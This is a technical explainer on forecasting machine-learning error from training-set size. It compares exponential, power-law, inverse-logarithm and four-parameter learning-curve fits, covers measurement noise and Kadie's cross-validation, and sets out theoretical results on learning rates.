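# Predicting model error from training-set size: fitting exponential, inverse-log and power-law learning curves and choosing between them

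## Learning curves and the measurements behind a forecast

A learning curve gives a machine-learning model's error on new data as a function of the number of training examples. It usually falls steeply at first and then flattens. Someone who has measured the error at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, and cannot yet train on more, may want to estimate it at 40,000 or 400,000. The usual method is to fit a short formula, such as an exponential or a power law in the number of examples, to the measured errors and calculate its value at the larger size. The forecast is based on only a handful of measurements, so it matters how they are made and how far off each one can be.

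Curve fitting of this kind began in psychology. Thurstone (1919), in *The Learning Curve Equation*, tried some forty equations on published records of human learning and settled on a hyperbola, which fitted better than an exponential. Thurstone then applied it to weekly four-minute typing tests taken by 51 students at a Pittsburgh business school. The fitted curve levelled off at 216 words per test, a speed the group had not yet reached, and Thurstone warned that this limit held only if learning continued after the measurements as uniformly as it had during them. The fit was good partly because Thurstone had left out twelve of the 63 complete records, most of them for having curves of the wrong shape.

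In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories forecast the error of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. Their new neural network for reading handwritten digits would need three weeks of training on the full set of 60,000 images. They measured its error at three smaller training-set sizes and extrapolated with a power law, which predicted that at 60,000 images the new network's error would be less than half the old network's. They then trained it on the full set, and the measured error was close to the forecast.

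### An average over training sets

Two training sets of the same size, drawn from the same source, give two different models with different errors. The learning curve therefore has to be an average. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of the field, define it in two steps. A learner A (a training procedure) turns a training set S into a model, and the risk R of that model is its average loss on fresh data from the same source. For a classifier, that is simply the share of new cases it gets wrong. The learning curve is then

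e(n) = E[ R(A(Sₙ)) ],

where the expectation E runs over all training sets Sₙ of n examples. A curve from one particular series of training sets, which Viering and Loog call an individual learning curve, can stray a long way from this average.

Neural-network engineers often use "learning curve" for a different plot, loss against training steps with the training set held fixed. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, call the plot against the number of examples the observation learning curve and the plot against steps the iteration learning curve. If a model trains on n examples until its loss stops improving, the level at which its iteration curve settles is one point on the observation curve.

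Confusing curves of error against training steps with curves of error against training examples leads to false claims about shape. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step, removes a constant share of the remaining error at each step when the loss function is well behaved, so its curve against steps is exponential. Measured curves against examples mostly look like power laws. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) adds a third relation also called a learning curve, the scaling law, which gives loss as a function of model size, data and computation together. Novikov argues that calling a learning curve "exponential" is meaningless without specifying the horizontal axis.

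### Choosing sizes and making the points

An anchor is a training-set size at which someone has measured the error. Mohr and van Rijn adopted the word because "sample size" already has too many meanings in machine learning. Anchors usually form a geometric series, each a fixed multiple of the one before. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples can change the error a great deal, while going from 63,000 to 64,000 hardly changes it, so evenly spaced anchors would crowd into the flat part of the curve. Doubling the size each time also limits the total training time. With anchors at 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 64,000, the six smaller sizes add up to 63,000 examples. If training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, those six runs together take about as long as the single run at 64,000.

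Some researchers space anchors much more closely. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) is a database of learning curves for 28 learners on 265 datasets. Its anchors start at 16 examples and grow by a factor of 2^(1/8), about 1.09, giving 16, 18, 20, 21, 23 and so on, and doubling every eight steps. The anchors in an earlier version doubled every two steps, which is coarse enough that they can miss a hump in the curve.

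The routine at each anchor is to draw a random subset of that size, train on it, measure the error on held-out examples, then repeat with other subsets and average the errors. Yan and colleagues repeat this 25 times per anchor. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), a study of motion-sensor data, uses ten training-set sizes with repeated subsets and one fixed test set, then fits a logarithmic curve to the averaged accuracies to estimate how many examples each task needs. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports a curve with 30 random subsets per size, except at two and three million records, where it uses only one. This exception matters because the largest anchors are closest to the sizes a forecaster cares about.

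Tuning and preprocessing can both distort a learning curve. Many learners have settings that the user must tune, and the best values can depend heavily on n. Viering and Loog recommend tuning again for every training set, since fixed settings give a worse curve than the learner could achieve. If a researcher fills in missing values using averages from the entire dataset and then trains on 50 examples, information from the other examples leaks into that anchor. Yan and colleagues consider this acceptable when picking the best learner for data one already has, but not when estimating how much data one needs, because a person with only 50 examples would not have those averages.

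### Kadie's generalized cross-validation

With millions of records, setting some aside for testing still leaves plenty for training. Kadie (1995) had only 307 cases of soybean disease, 303 of heart disease and 226 of hearing problems for *Seer*, a doctoral thesis on predicting classifier accuracy, so each case had to be used for both training and testing.

Ordinary cross-validation is the standard way to do that. One shuffles the examples, cuts them into slices, holds out each slice in turn for testing and trains on everything else. But with 101 examples and 20 slices the training sets all contain 95 or 96 examples, which gives two neighbouring anchors and no curve. Kadie's remedy was to run the procedure once for every anchor and throw away the surplus training examples. (Statisticians also use the name "generalized cross-validation" for an unrelated formula.) For 101 examples and an anchor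 of 45 it goes like this:

1. Shuffle the 101 examples and cut them into three slices, of 33, 34 and 34.
2. Hold out one slice. From the 67 or 68 examples that remain, draw 45 at random without replacement.
3. Train on those 45, test on the held-out slice, and write down three numbers: the training-set size, the number of test examples, and how many of them the model got right.
4. Do the same with each of the other slices held out, then move to the next anchor and shuffle again.

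There must be enough slices that holding one out leaves more examples than the anchor requires. Kadie used ten by default and more for the largest anchors. At every anchor, each example is tested exactly once, so the error at 45 training examples is measured on all 101.

### Two sources of noise

A measured point can miss the true curve because of which examples happened to be in the test set. If a model's true error is e and the test set has k independent examples, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, the same one that governs heads in k tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the measured error rate is

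√( e(1 − e) / k ).

For an error of 12.5% measured on 10,000 test examples, the standard error is 0.33 percentage points, so the measurement is compatible with a true error from about 11.8% to 13.2%. If doubling the training set lowers the error by only 0.3 points, that gain is smaller than one standard error. With Kadie's 101 examples, the standard error is ten times as large, 3.3 points.

The other source of noise is which examples are drawn for the training set. Kadie gives the example of a decision-tree learner that makes an extra split with 50 examples that it did not make with 49, and becomes less accurate as a result. Even a very large test set would not remove this dip in accuracy. To represent both kinds of noise when fitting curves by maximum likelihood (an alternative to least squares), Kadie used a two-stage distribution called the beta-binomial. In the first stage, the trained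 model's accuracy varies around the curve. In the second, the number of correct answers varies around the number expected from that accuracy. Many learners also add randomness, such as random starting weights, and in practice this is averaged together with the variation from the choice of training examples.

Averaging over thirty training sets per anchor cuts the noise from the training draw by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. If all thirty models are tested on the same examples, most of the test noise remains, because an unusually hard batch of test cases raises the error of every model. Reducing the test noise requires more test examples.

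Repeating the training draw also has limited value, because all the subsets come from one pool. Two random draws of 90 examples from a pool of 100 must share at least 80, so their errors will agree closely, but this agreement is very weak evidence of the error a different pool would have given.

Kadie's experiments show how much a forecast can depend on which cases are sampled. For the hearing data, Kadie drew 100 of the 226 cases, built a learning curve from those 100, and forecast the accuracy with 218 training examples. Kadie repeated this thirty times with different draws. Cross-validation on all 226 cases gave an accuracy of 78.8%. The best forecast matched that figure, the median was 71.7% and the worst was 60.6%, even though the forecasts extrapolated to little more than twice the data. The curve behind the worst forecast fitted its measured points as well as the curve behind the best.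 In the heart data, one draw of 100 cases showed accuracies above 80%, while the full set gave 75.2%. The fit could not reveal these errors, because they came from which 100 cases were drawn.

### Points that share test examples

The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume that the errors in the data points are independent, which is rarely true of points on a learning curve. In Kadie's procedure, the cases that test the models trained on 49 examples also test those trained on 50. Using a fixed test set at every training-set size creates the same kind of dependence. Kadie concluded that good confidence intervals for the forecasts could not be obtained, and called this inevitable with so little data.

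When every anchor uses the same test set, a test set that happens to be easy lowers the measured error at all of them, so it shifts the curve more than it bends it. This makes the level of the curve less accurate, along with any estimate of the asymptote, the error that the curve approaches as n grows without limit. However, differences between anchors are more precise than they would be with separate test sets. Yan and colleagues use this to check whether a curve really rises between two sizes, comparing the errors pair by pair on splits that are the same at both sizes.

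### Inside the measured range and beyond it

Estimating the error at 3,000 examples from measurements at 2,000 and 4,000 is interpolation. Any smooth curve through the neighbouring points will give nearly the same answer. Extrapolation goes past the largest anchor, where only the formula determines the answer. The extrapolation factor, the forecast size divided by the largest measured size, is a convenient measure of this distance. In the opening example, a forecast for 40,000 examples has a factor of 10, and one for 400,000 has a factor of 100.

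Noise in the measured errors harms extrapolation more than interpolation, and it can bias forecasts in one direction. Laber, Shedden and Yang (2018), in *An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems*, studied the common method of measuring errors on subsets and fitting a power law that cannot rise. This constraint keeps the fitted curve flat when noise makes the measured errors rise, but it does not correct the curve when noise makes them fall too fast. Averaged over many training sets, the forecasts are therefore too optimistic, even though the noise in the measurements is unbiased.

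People accept these risks because the alternative is often to spend the money first and find out afterwards. One use of a forecast is deciding how much data to collect. Kadie had in mind medical and equipment diagnosis, where preparing a single case can take days. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the smallest n at which the average model is good enough from the smallest n at which, say, 80% of training sets would yield a good enough model. The learning curve gives only the first. But a hospital will collect only one dataset, so the second, stricter target is often the sensible one, and it requires knowing the spread of model performance at each size as well as the mean.

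The other use is to stop compute-intensive training early, or avoid starting it. A quick way to choose between several classifiers is to train them all on a small subset and keep the best one. Cortes and colleagues illustrate how this can fail. In their example, the classifier with the lowest error at 10,000 examples is an inferior choice when the full database holds more than 15,000, because the learning curves cross. A single measurement per classifier cannot reveal the crossing, but measurements at several training-set sizes (anchors) can, if the formula fitted to them has roughly the right shape.

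## The curve forms and what each says about more data

Three formulas do most of the work in forecasting error from training-set size. Each adds a shrinking term to a constant:

- EXP3, the exponential: e(n) = c + a·exp(−b·n)
- POW3, the power law with an offset: e(n) = c + a·n^(−α)
- ILOG2, the inverse logarithm: e(n) = c + a/ln(n)

The digit in each name is the number of parameters. The constant c is the asymptote, and the shrinking term is the excess error, the part that more data would eventually remove. The parameter b sets how fast the excess shrinks in EXP3, and the exponent α does so in POW3. ILOG2 has no such parameter, so every ILOG2 curve loses exactly a quarter of its excess error between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, whatever the learner or data. The scale a equals the excess error at n = 0 in EXP3, at n = 1 in POW3 and at n ≈ 2.7 in ILOG2. Nobody measures error at those sizes,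 so a value of a means little by itself.

Many papers plot accuracy instead of error, which flips the signs. An accuracy curve c − a·n^(−α) is POW3 subtracted from 1, with an error asymptote of 1 − c. The name a paper gives a curve also needs checking. *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (Chang, Rashid and colleagues, 2023), which forecasts the accuracy of text classifiers, lists a·N^b as its "exponential" function. This is a power law, because the number of examples N is the base and not the exponent, so the results reported for it have no bearing on EXP3.

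ILOG2 is the least common of the three. Kolachina, Cancedda and colleagues (2012) used it in *Prediction of Learning Curves in Machine Translation* to help estimate how much text a customer should pay to have translated by hand for training a translation system. They measured training data in sentences and quality by BLEU, which scores how closely machine output matches human translations from 0 to 1. They chose six formulas that always rise, rise ever more slowly and stay below a ceiling, including ILOG2, c − a/log(x), and fitted them to 96 curves from 30 combinations of language pair and subject. ILOG2 was the only one of the six with two parameters. In preliminary runs, two-parameter exponentials and power laws had fitted too loosely, and formulas with five or more parameters had given unstable solutions. Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) later tested ILOG2 on a much larger scale in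 *LCDB 1.0*, the predecessor of the LCDB 1.1 database, alongside fourteen other formulas and a flat line.

### What halving the excess error costs

Suppose a classifier gets 15% of cases wrong after 1,000 training examples, and its error would level off at 5%. The excess error is 10 percentage points, and the number of examples needed to cut that excess to 5 points depends on the formula used for the learning curve.

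Under EXP3, adding m examples multiplies the excess by exp(−b·m). Setting that factor to ½ gives m = (ln 2)/b, or about 0.693/b. Since m doesn't depend on the starting size n, every halving requires the same number of extra examples. With b = 0.001, that number is about 693.

Under POW3, multiplying n by k multiplies the excess by k^(−α). The excess halves when k = 2^(1/α), so each halving requires multiplying n by the same factor. That factor is 4 for α = 0.5 and 1,024 for α = 0.1.

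Under ILOG2, the excess at training-set size n is a/ln(n). Halving it requires a new size m with ln(m) = 2·ln(n), so m = n². Each halving therefore takes 1,000 times as much data starting from a thousand examples, and a million times as much starting from a million.

| Form | Excess 10 points | 5 points | 2.5 points | 1.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, b = 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,693 | 2,386 | 3,079 |
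| POW3, α = 0.5 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| POW3, α = 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,024,000 | about 1 billion | about 1 trillion |
| ILOG2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 10²⁴ |

Under POW3, when α is small, the amount of data needed to halve the excess error is very sensitive to the exact value of α. Halving it takes about 320 times the data at α = 0.12 and about 5,800 times at α = 0.08. This matters for large neural networks, for which Viering and Loog report that Hestness and colleagues (2017) found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 across translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Halving the excess error takes about 7 times the data at α = 0.35 and about 20,000 times at α = 0.07.

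Under EXP3, every halving of the excess error takes the same number of extra examples, and this property of the formula can be mistaken for a finding about the learner. In *SpiderNets*, Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues (2025) trained image models to predict how frightening people find pictures of spiders. They fitted EXP3 to the error at seven training-set sizes between 50 and 313 images, then reported how many images each model needed for 50% and 95% of its total improvement. These milestones were 45 to 59 and 194 to 255 images for two transformers, a recent type of network, and 91 to 102 and 392 to 439 for two convolutional networks, an older type. In each case the larger milestone is about 4.3 times the smaller, because the ratio is ln 20/ln 2 = 4.32 on any EXP3 curve. The data determined only b, which does not affect this ratio. Under POW3 with α = 0.5, by contrast, going from half of the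 excess to a twentieth of it takes 100 times the data. The 95% milestones for the convolutional networks also lie beyond the 313 images available, so they could not be checked.

### The gain from one more example

The slope of each curve gives the gain from one more example. Under EXP3 the next example removes a share b of the remaining excess error, the same share at any size. Under POW3 the share is α/n, and under ILOG2 it is 1/(n·ln(n)). For the curves in the example above, the gains in thousandths of a percentage point are:

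| Form | At 1,000 examples | At 10,000 | At 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, b = 0.001 | 10 | 0.0012 | practically 0 |
| POW3, α = 0.5 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.0050 |
| POW3, α = 0.1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.0063 |
| ILOG2 | 1.4 | 0.081 | 0.0052 |

At 1,000 examples, each added example reduces error most under the exponential, about seven times as much as under ILOG2. By 10,000, the exponential has only a thousandth of a point of excess error left. By 100,000, the order of the other curves has changed. The power law with α = 0.1 now gains the most per example because it still has 6.3 points of excess error, while the one with α = 0.5 has only 1.

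A curve can look flat while most of the removable error remains. Mohr and van Rijn define a pre-exponential point, the smallest anchor from which multiplying the data by some factor, such as 2, improves the error by less than some margin, such as 0.01. After that point, even small gains need exponentially more data. With those settings, the EXP3 curve reaches its pre-exponential point at about 3,300 examples, with 1 percentage point of removable error left. The POW3 curve with α = 0.5 reaches it at about 8,600 examples with 3.4 percentage points left, and the ILOG2 curve at about 720 examples with 10.5 left. Stopping there would be sensible in all three cases because doubling the data improves the error so little, but the ILOG2 learner would still be far from its limit.

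### ILOG2 and power laws over a short range

If the asymptote is known, plotting the logarithm of the excess error against the logarithm of n tests for a power law. POW3 gives a straight line with slope −α. EXP3 gives a straight line when the horizontal axis shows n itself. On the log-log plot, ILOG2 bends, with slope −1/ln(n) at size n, which is −0.145 at 1,000 examples, −0.109 at 10,000 and −0.072 at a million. Over a tenfold range of n, the bend is slight and the curve resembles a power law with a low exponent.

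In practice we don't know the asymptote and have to estimate it along with the other parameters, which makes the two forms much harder to tell apart. In the example, the ILOG2 curve e(n) = 5 + 69.1/ln(n), in percent, falls from 15% at 1,000 training examples to 12.5% at 10,000. The POW3 curve e(n) = 9.29 + 31.7·n^(−0.248) stays within about 0.01 percentage points of it over that range. With 10,000 test cases, the test noise at 12.5% error is 0.33 points, thirty times that gap, so no realistic set of measurements between 1,000 and 10,000 training examples could separate the curves.

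Even at a million examples, an extrapolation factor of 100, the forecasts differ only modestly, at 10.0% from ILOG2 and 10.3% from POW3, but their asymptotes are far apart, at 5% and 9.3%. In general, matching the slope and curvature of the two forms against ln(n) shows that, near any size n, the POW3 curve closest to a given ILOG2 curve has an exponent of 2/ln(n) and an asymptote halfway between the current error and ILOG2's asymptote. So a forecaster who fits ILOG2 will conclude that more data could remove about twice as much error as a forecaster who fits POW3 to the same points. The matching exponent is 0.29 at a thousand examples and 0.145 at a million, well inside the range that Hestness and colleagues reported, so the fitted exponent would not help to tell the two forms apart either.

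### Units of measurement and the pole at n = 1

EXP3 and POW3 give the same forecast whether training data is counted in documents or in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), as they should. If every document holds 500 tokens, switching to tokens divides b by 500 in EXP3 and multiplies a by 500^α in POW3, which leaves the fitted curve unchanged.

ILOG2 lacks this property because ln(k·n) = ln(k) + ln(n), so a change of units adds a constant to the denominator that neither a nor c can absorb. (Changing the base of the logarithm only rescales a.) Suppose the error is 15% at 1,000 documents and 12.5% at 10,000. With n in documents, the ILOG2 curve through both points has an asymptote of 5% and forecasts 10.0% error at a million documents. With n in tokens, at 500 tokens per document, the curve forecasts 9.2% at a million documents and has an asymptote of −1.7%, which is an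 impossible error rate. The result of the squaring rule also depends on the unit. Squaring 1,000 documents gives a million documents, but squaring the equivalent 500,000 tokens gives 250 billion tokens, or 500 million documents.

If Kolachina and colleagues had counted words instead of sentences, their ILOG2 forecasts would have changed noticeably, while their EXP3 and POW3 forecasts would have stayed much the same. Anyone who uses ILOG2 should therefore state the unit and treat the choice of unit as part of the model.

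One repair is to estimate the unit from the data. Kadie did this for a different family of curves by dividing the number of examples by a parameter d, which stretches or compresses the curve along the size axis. Doing the same to ILOG2 gives c + a/ln(n/d), which adds a third parameter to fit.

ILOG2 also has a pole at n = 1, where ln(n) is zero and the formula gives an infinite error. Kadie considers a learner that sees a single example and gives every later case the same label. If 90% of cases belong to one class and 10% to the other, its expected accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so its true error is only 18%. POW3 is also useless at such sizes (with α = 0.5, the curve in the example gives an error of 321% at n = 1), but it stays finite. The pole is harmless when anchors count single examples and start in the dozens, but it causes trouble when sizes are recorded in thousands. An anchor of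 1,000 examples then becomes n = 1, and an anchor of 500 becomes n = 0.5, where the logarithm is negative and the formula puts the error below its own asymptote.

### Forms with no asymptote, or only an asymptote of zero

The plain logarithm, LOG2, is e(n) = c − a·ln(n), where c is the value at n = 1. Every tenfold increase in data lowers the error by the same amount, so the curve has no asymptote. Fitted to the same two measurements, it falls by 2.5 points for each factor of ten, reaches zero at a billion examples and is negative beyond that. Viering and Loog object on these grounds to a report by Sun and colleagues that the precision of an image model grew logarithmically with the size of an internal Google dataset. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so the relation must fail at some point. The three conditions that Kolachina and colleagues imposed excluded LOG2 for the same reason.

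LOG2 can still describe a limited range well, and it is closely related to the other forms. POW3 approaches it as α shrinks towards zero and a grows to compensate. ILOG2 approaches it as the unit of counting becomes finer, which is why switching from documents to tokens pushed the asymptote below zero.

The two-parameter forms POW2, a·n^(−α), and EXP2, a·exp(−b·n), leave out c, so they level off only at an error of zero, which is too low for most real problems. Kadie gives the example of a dataset in which 10% of the labels are wrong, so that even an ideal classifier would appear to make about 10% errors when scored against them. A POW2 curve through 15% at 1,000 examples and 12.5% at 10,000 passes below 10% at about 167,000 examples and keeps falling. Dropping c makes the fit easier and more stable, which can be worthwhile when the error is still far above its asymptote. Close to the asymptote,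 it always makes forecasts too optimistic.

### Four-parameter forms

Yan and colleagues fit three four-parameter forms. Each includes simpler forms as special or limiting cases, so fitting the data can determine where between them a curve lies.

POW4 is c + a·(n + d)^(−α), a power law with a shift d that moves its starting point. With d = 0 it is POW3. As d and α grow together with α/d held constant, it approaches EXP3 with b = α/d. Chang and colleagues write POW4 with the scale factor inside the bracket, which is equivalent. Kolachina and colleagues print a minus sign in front of n inside the bracket, so their version works at large n only if the fitted coefficient is negative.

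WBL4, the stretched exponential, is c + a·exp(−b·n^d). With d = 1 it is EXP3, and as d shrinks towards zero with b·d held constant, it becomes POW3 with α = b·d. For d between 0 and 1, the number of extra examples needed to halve the excess error lies between those for EXP3 and POW3. With d = 0.5, each halving adds a fixed amount to the square root of n. If b = 0.05, the excess error at 1,000 examples has halved by about 2,070 examples, halved again by 3,520 and again by 5,360. The extra examples needed rise from 1,070 to 1,450 to 1,840, faster than under EXP3 and far more slowly than under POW3.

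MMF4, named after Morgan, Mercer and Flodin, is (a·b + c·n^d)/(b + n^d), which equals c + (a − c)/(1 + n^d/b). The parameter a is the finite error with no training data, and c is again the asymptote. For large n, the excess error above c falls as a power law with exponent d, so halving it takes 2^(1/d) times as much data. With d = 1 the curve is a hyperbola, the shape Thurstone chose for the typists.

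As long as their parameters are positive, none of these three forms has ILOG2 as a special case. Some other formulas that Mohr and colleagues tried are duplicates. EXP4 is WBL4 with the scale a written as the exponential of another parameter, and EXPD3 is EXP3 with a written as a difference. When duplicates score differently, the fitting procedure is the cause, because both formulas describe the same curves.

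The fourth parameter also allows more shapes. If d is greater than 1, WBL4 and MMF4 are S-shaped, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. They can therefore fit the curve of a learner that improves little until it has enough data and then improves suddenly, a pattern Yan and colleagues found in some curves of small neural networks. POW4 cannot, because with a positive scale and exponent its gains always shrink. With the usual parameter signs, all three forms only fall, so none can fit a curve where error rises for a while as the training set grows.

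## Why a learner might follow one form and not another

ILOG2 and POW3 can match the same measurements almost exactly and still give different predictions of how much more data would reduce error, so it would be useful to have a reason to prefer one form before taking any measurements. That reason could come from simple models of learning, in which one derives the curve instead of fitting it, or from theorems about how fast a learner can improve.

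### A learner that only memorizes

Imagine a learner that copes with any situation it has met before and fails on any new one. Novikov uses this model for learners of all kinds, and Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, uses it for a program that labels items, such as words, by looking them up among the examples it has stored. Suppose situation k comes up with probability pₖ, independently each time. After n examples, the chance that it has not yet come up is (1 − pₖ)ⁿ, and the chance that the next case belongs to it is pₖ. Adding over all situations gives the expected error:

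e(n) = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ.

Statisticians call this sum the missing mass. The learner never changes in this model, so the shape of the curve depends only on how common each situation is.

If K situations are equally common, the error is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−n/K). This is EXP3 with b = 1/K and an asymptote of zero.

Now suppose that the k-th most common situation has probability pₖ = ζ·k^(−(1+β)), where β is positive and ζ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Word frequencies in text roughly follow such a rule, known as Zipf's law. Two steps give the approximate curve:

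1. After n examples, a situation has probably come up if n·pₖ is above 1, and probably has not if n·pₖ is below 1. The boundary lies at k* = (ζn)^(1/(1+β)).
2. The error is roughly the total probability of the situations beyond k*. Replacing the sum with an integral gives (ζ/β)·k*^(−β), which is proportional to n^(−β/(1+β)).

Novikov's fuller calculation changes the constant but not the exponent. The power law has α = β/(1+β), so α is 1/2 when β = 1 and 1/3 when β = 0.5. To produce the exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues measured, the frequencies would have to fall as k^(−1.08) to k^(−1.54). Hutter built the model to explain such small exponents, because a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters ordinarily gives an exponent of 1/2 or 1.

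Lighter tails make the error fall faster, but only up to a point. If each situation is rarer than the last by a fixed factor, the error falls as 1/n, and Hutter shows that it can't fall much faster for any infinite list of situations. A situation with probability p has about a 37% chance of still being missing after 1/p examples, so at n = 1/p it alone adds about 0.37/n to the error. An infinite list always contains rarer situations that do the same at larger n, so the curve can never settle into an exponential decline.

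The asymptote is zero in all of these cases. Novikov obtains a positive asymptote by adding forgetting. If the learner masters a situation with probability w when it comes up, and forgets a mastered one with probability u, the error levels off at u/(w + u).

The model leaves out generalization, a major omission that Novikov acknowledges. A lookup table that has stored "invoice" gets no help with "invoices", whereas a real learner treats many different inputs alike. The frequencies that matter for a real learner are therefore those of the groups of inputs it treats alike, which can't be counted directly from the data.

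### A tail heavy enough for the inverse logarithm

The same model produces ILOG2 only if the probabilities have a heavier tail. They can't be proportional to 1/k over an infinite list, because the sum would be infinite. Dividing by ln²k is enough to make it finite, so let pₖ = A/(k·ln²k) for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on, with A ≈ 0.474.

The two steps above still apply. The boundary k* satisfies k*·ln²k* = A·n, so ln k* equals ln n minus a correction that grows only like ln(ln n). The total probability beyond k* is the integral of A/(k·ln²k) from k* to infinity, which is A/ln k*. For very large n, the error is therefore close to A/ln n, which is ILOG2 with an asymptote of zero.

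This result is derived for a memorizing learner, not measured on a real one. It agrees with a general theorem by Karlin, which *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) restates. If x·ℓ(x) is the number of situations with probability at least 1/x, and this number grows almost in proportion to x, the missing mass approaches the integral of ℓ(u)/u from n to infinity. Here ℓ(u) is A/ln²u for large u, so the integral is A/ln n. Hutter's quick approximation gives 1/ln²n instead, which is wrong for this tail because it assumes that most of the error comes from situations with probability near 1/n. Here, most of it comes from far rarer situations.

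The error approaches A/ln n very slowly. Summing the series gives an error of 12.3% at 1,000 examples and 5.2% at a million, while A/ln n gives 6.9% and 3.4%. An ILOG2 curve through the two summed values has an asymptote of −1.9%, although the true asymptote is zero. Replacing n with n/d, a fix taken from Kadie, removes most of the gap, but the best d rises from about 20 at 1,000 examples to about 110 at a million. So even a learner with exactly the right kind of data would not follow ILOG2 closely at sizes anyone is likely to measure.

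The justification for ILOG2 is also narrow, because it requires a tail heavier than any of the form k^(−(1+β)). Those tails all eventually give a power law, however small β is.

### Results for particular learners

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, can have an exactly exponential learning curve without using a lookup table. Viering and Loog trace the first provably exponential learning curve to Cover and Hart's analysis of this method. When two equally common classes lie far apart, the classifier errs only if all n training examples came from the other class, which has probability 2^(−n). The coverage model gives the same formula for two equally common situations.

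If the classes overlap, the same classifier has a different curve. Peterson studied cases spread evenly between 0 and 1, where a case at x belongs to the first class with probability x. The error is then

1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

For large n, the second term is close to 1.5/n², a power law with an exponent of 2. The two examples differ only in the problem the learner is given.

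Other results give POW3 with α = 1 and also fix the scale a in advance. They concern cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes a model for giving the correct label a low probability. Amari analysed the Gibbs learner, which picks at random among the models that fit every training example, and found a loss of about d/n, where d is the number of parameters. For noisy labels, Amari and Murata found a loss of H₀ + d/(2n) under maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training labels most probable. Here H₀ is the lowest loss any model could reach, and doubling the data halves the part of the loss above H₀.

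These formulas hold only in the limit of large n, so they are of little use for a network with more parameters than training examples. They also do not apply to the error rate, for which Amari and colleagues obtained an exponent of 2 instead of 1 when a range of parameter settings gives perfect answers.

Schwartz and colleagues' theory can produce both exponential and power-law curves. For problems where all inputs and labels are binary, their approximation gives an exponential curve at large n, with a rate set by the gap in error between the best model and the second best. As the gap shrinks to zero, the curve becomes a power law. Viering and Loog caution that these predictions differ quite a bit from Schwartz and colleagues' own simulations.

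### The three rates

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, studied how quickly the best possible learner's error can fall as the training-set size n grows. They assumed the realizable case, in which a class of classifiers contains one that is perfect for the data source, or ones as near to perfect as one likes. A class is learnable at rate R if a single learner keeps its expected error below C·R(c·n) for every such source, where the constants C and c may differ from source to source. They proved that, except for trivially small classes, either the best rate is exponential, or it is 1/n, or learning can be arbitrarily slow.

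When a learner chooses from a finite list of classifiers, its error falls exponentially. If ε is the smallest nonzero error on the list, the chance that some imperfect classifier gets all n training examples right is at most the length of the list times (1 − ε)ⁿ. A learner that must find a cut-off on a line, such as the temperature above which a machine fails, has an error that falls as 1/n, because the gap between the nearest readings on either side of the cut-off shrinks roughly in that proportion. If the class contains every possible classifier, then for any learner and any rate, however slow, some data source keeps the error above that rate at infinitely many training-set sizes.

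A class has an exponential rate exactly when it has no infinite Littlestone tree. Bousquet and colleagues use this term for a branching set of questions that goes on forever, where every sequence of answers fits some member of the class. Cut-offs on a line have such a tree, because one can ask about the point 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on without end, and every sequence of answers fits some cut-off.

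The possible rates depend on the learner as well as on the hypothesis class. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) covers learners that choose a classifier with the fewest training errors, and finds a fourth possible rate, ln(n)/n. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the earlier three-rate result from two labels to any fixed number of labels.

The theorem describes a class of classifiers rather than a particular data source, so a forecaster may need to consider forms other than an exponential and 1/n. When the best rate for the class is 1/n, some data sources are that slow, but others may give exponential curves. When learning can be arbitrarily slow, a particular source may still give a power law with an exponent of 0.1, or 1/ln n, or something much faster. The constants are unknown, so the theorem does not give the error at any particular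 n. It also covers only problems whose asymptote is zero.

### Why worst-case bounds do not fix the shape

Researchers have also defended power laws by appealing to the older PAC ("probably approximately correct") model. In the realizable case, the lowest worst-case error that any learner can guarantee from n training examples is of the order of V/n. Here V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way. This bound has the form of a power law with an exponent of 1, but it applies to many learning curves and need not resemble any of them.

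The memorizing learner shows how this happens. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, proved that with K situations the error is at most K/(e·n), where e is 2.718, however common or rare each situation is. The reason is that a term p(1 − p)ⁿ is largest when p = 1/(n+1), and even then is below 1/(e·n). They also found the worst distribution. Once n is somewhat larger than K, it consists of one very common situation and K − 1 rare ones, each with a probability close to 1/(n+1). So the worst distribution changes as n grows. For 1,000 situations, the errors are:

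| Probability of each rare situation | Error at 1,000 examples | At 10,000 | At 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 (all equally common) | 36.8% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1/10,000 | 9.0% | 3.7% | 0.0005% |
| 1/100,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.37% |
| Bound for any distribution | 36.8% | 3.7% | 0.37% |

Every row except the last is an exponential curve. The last row falls as 1/n because a different distribution has the highest error in each column. Bousquet and colleagues point out that observing the worst-case rate would require measuring learning curves for many data sources and keeping only the highest error at each size. Someone who plans to collect more data from one source will see just one of the exponential curves.

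A bound limits how high the error can be, which is useful when a fitted curve lies above it. The learning curve can have any shape below the bound, and Viering and Loog note that it may even wiggle.

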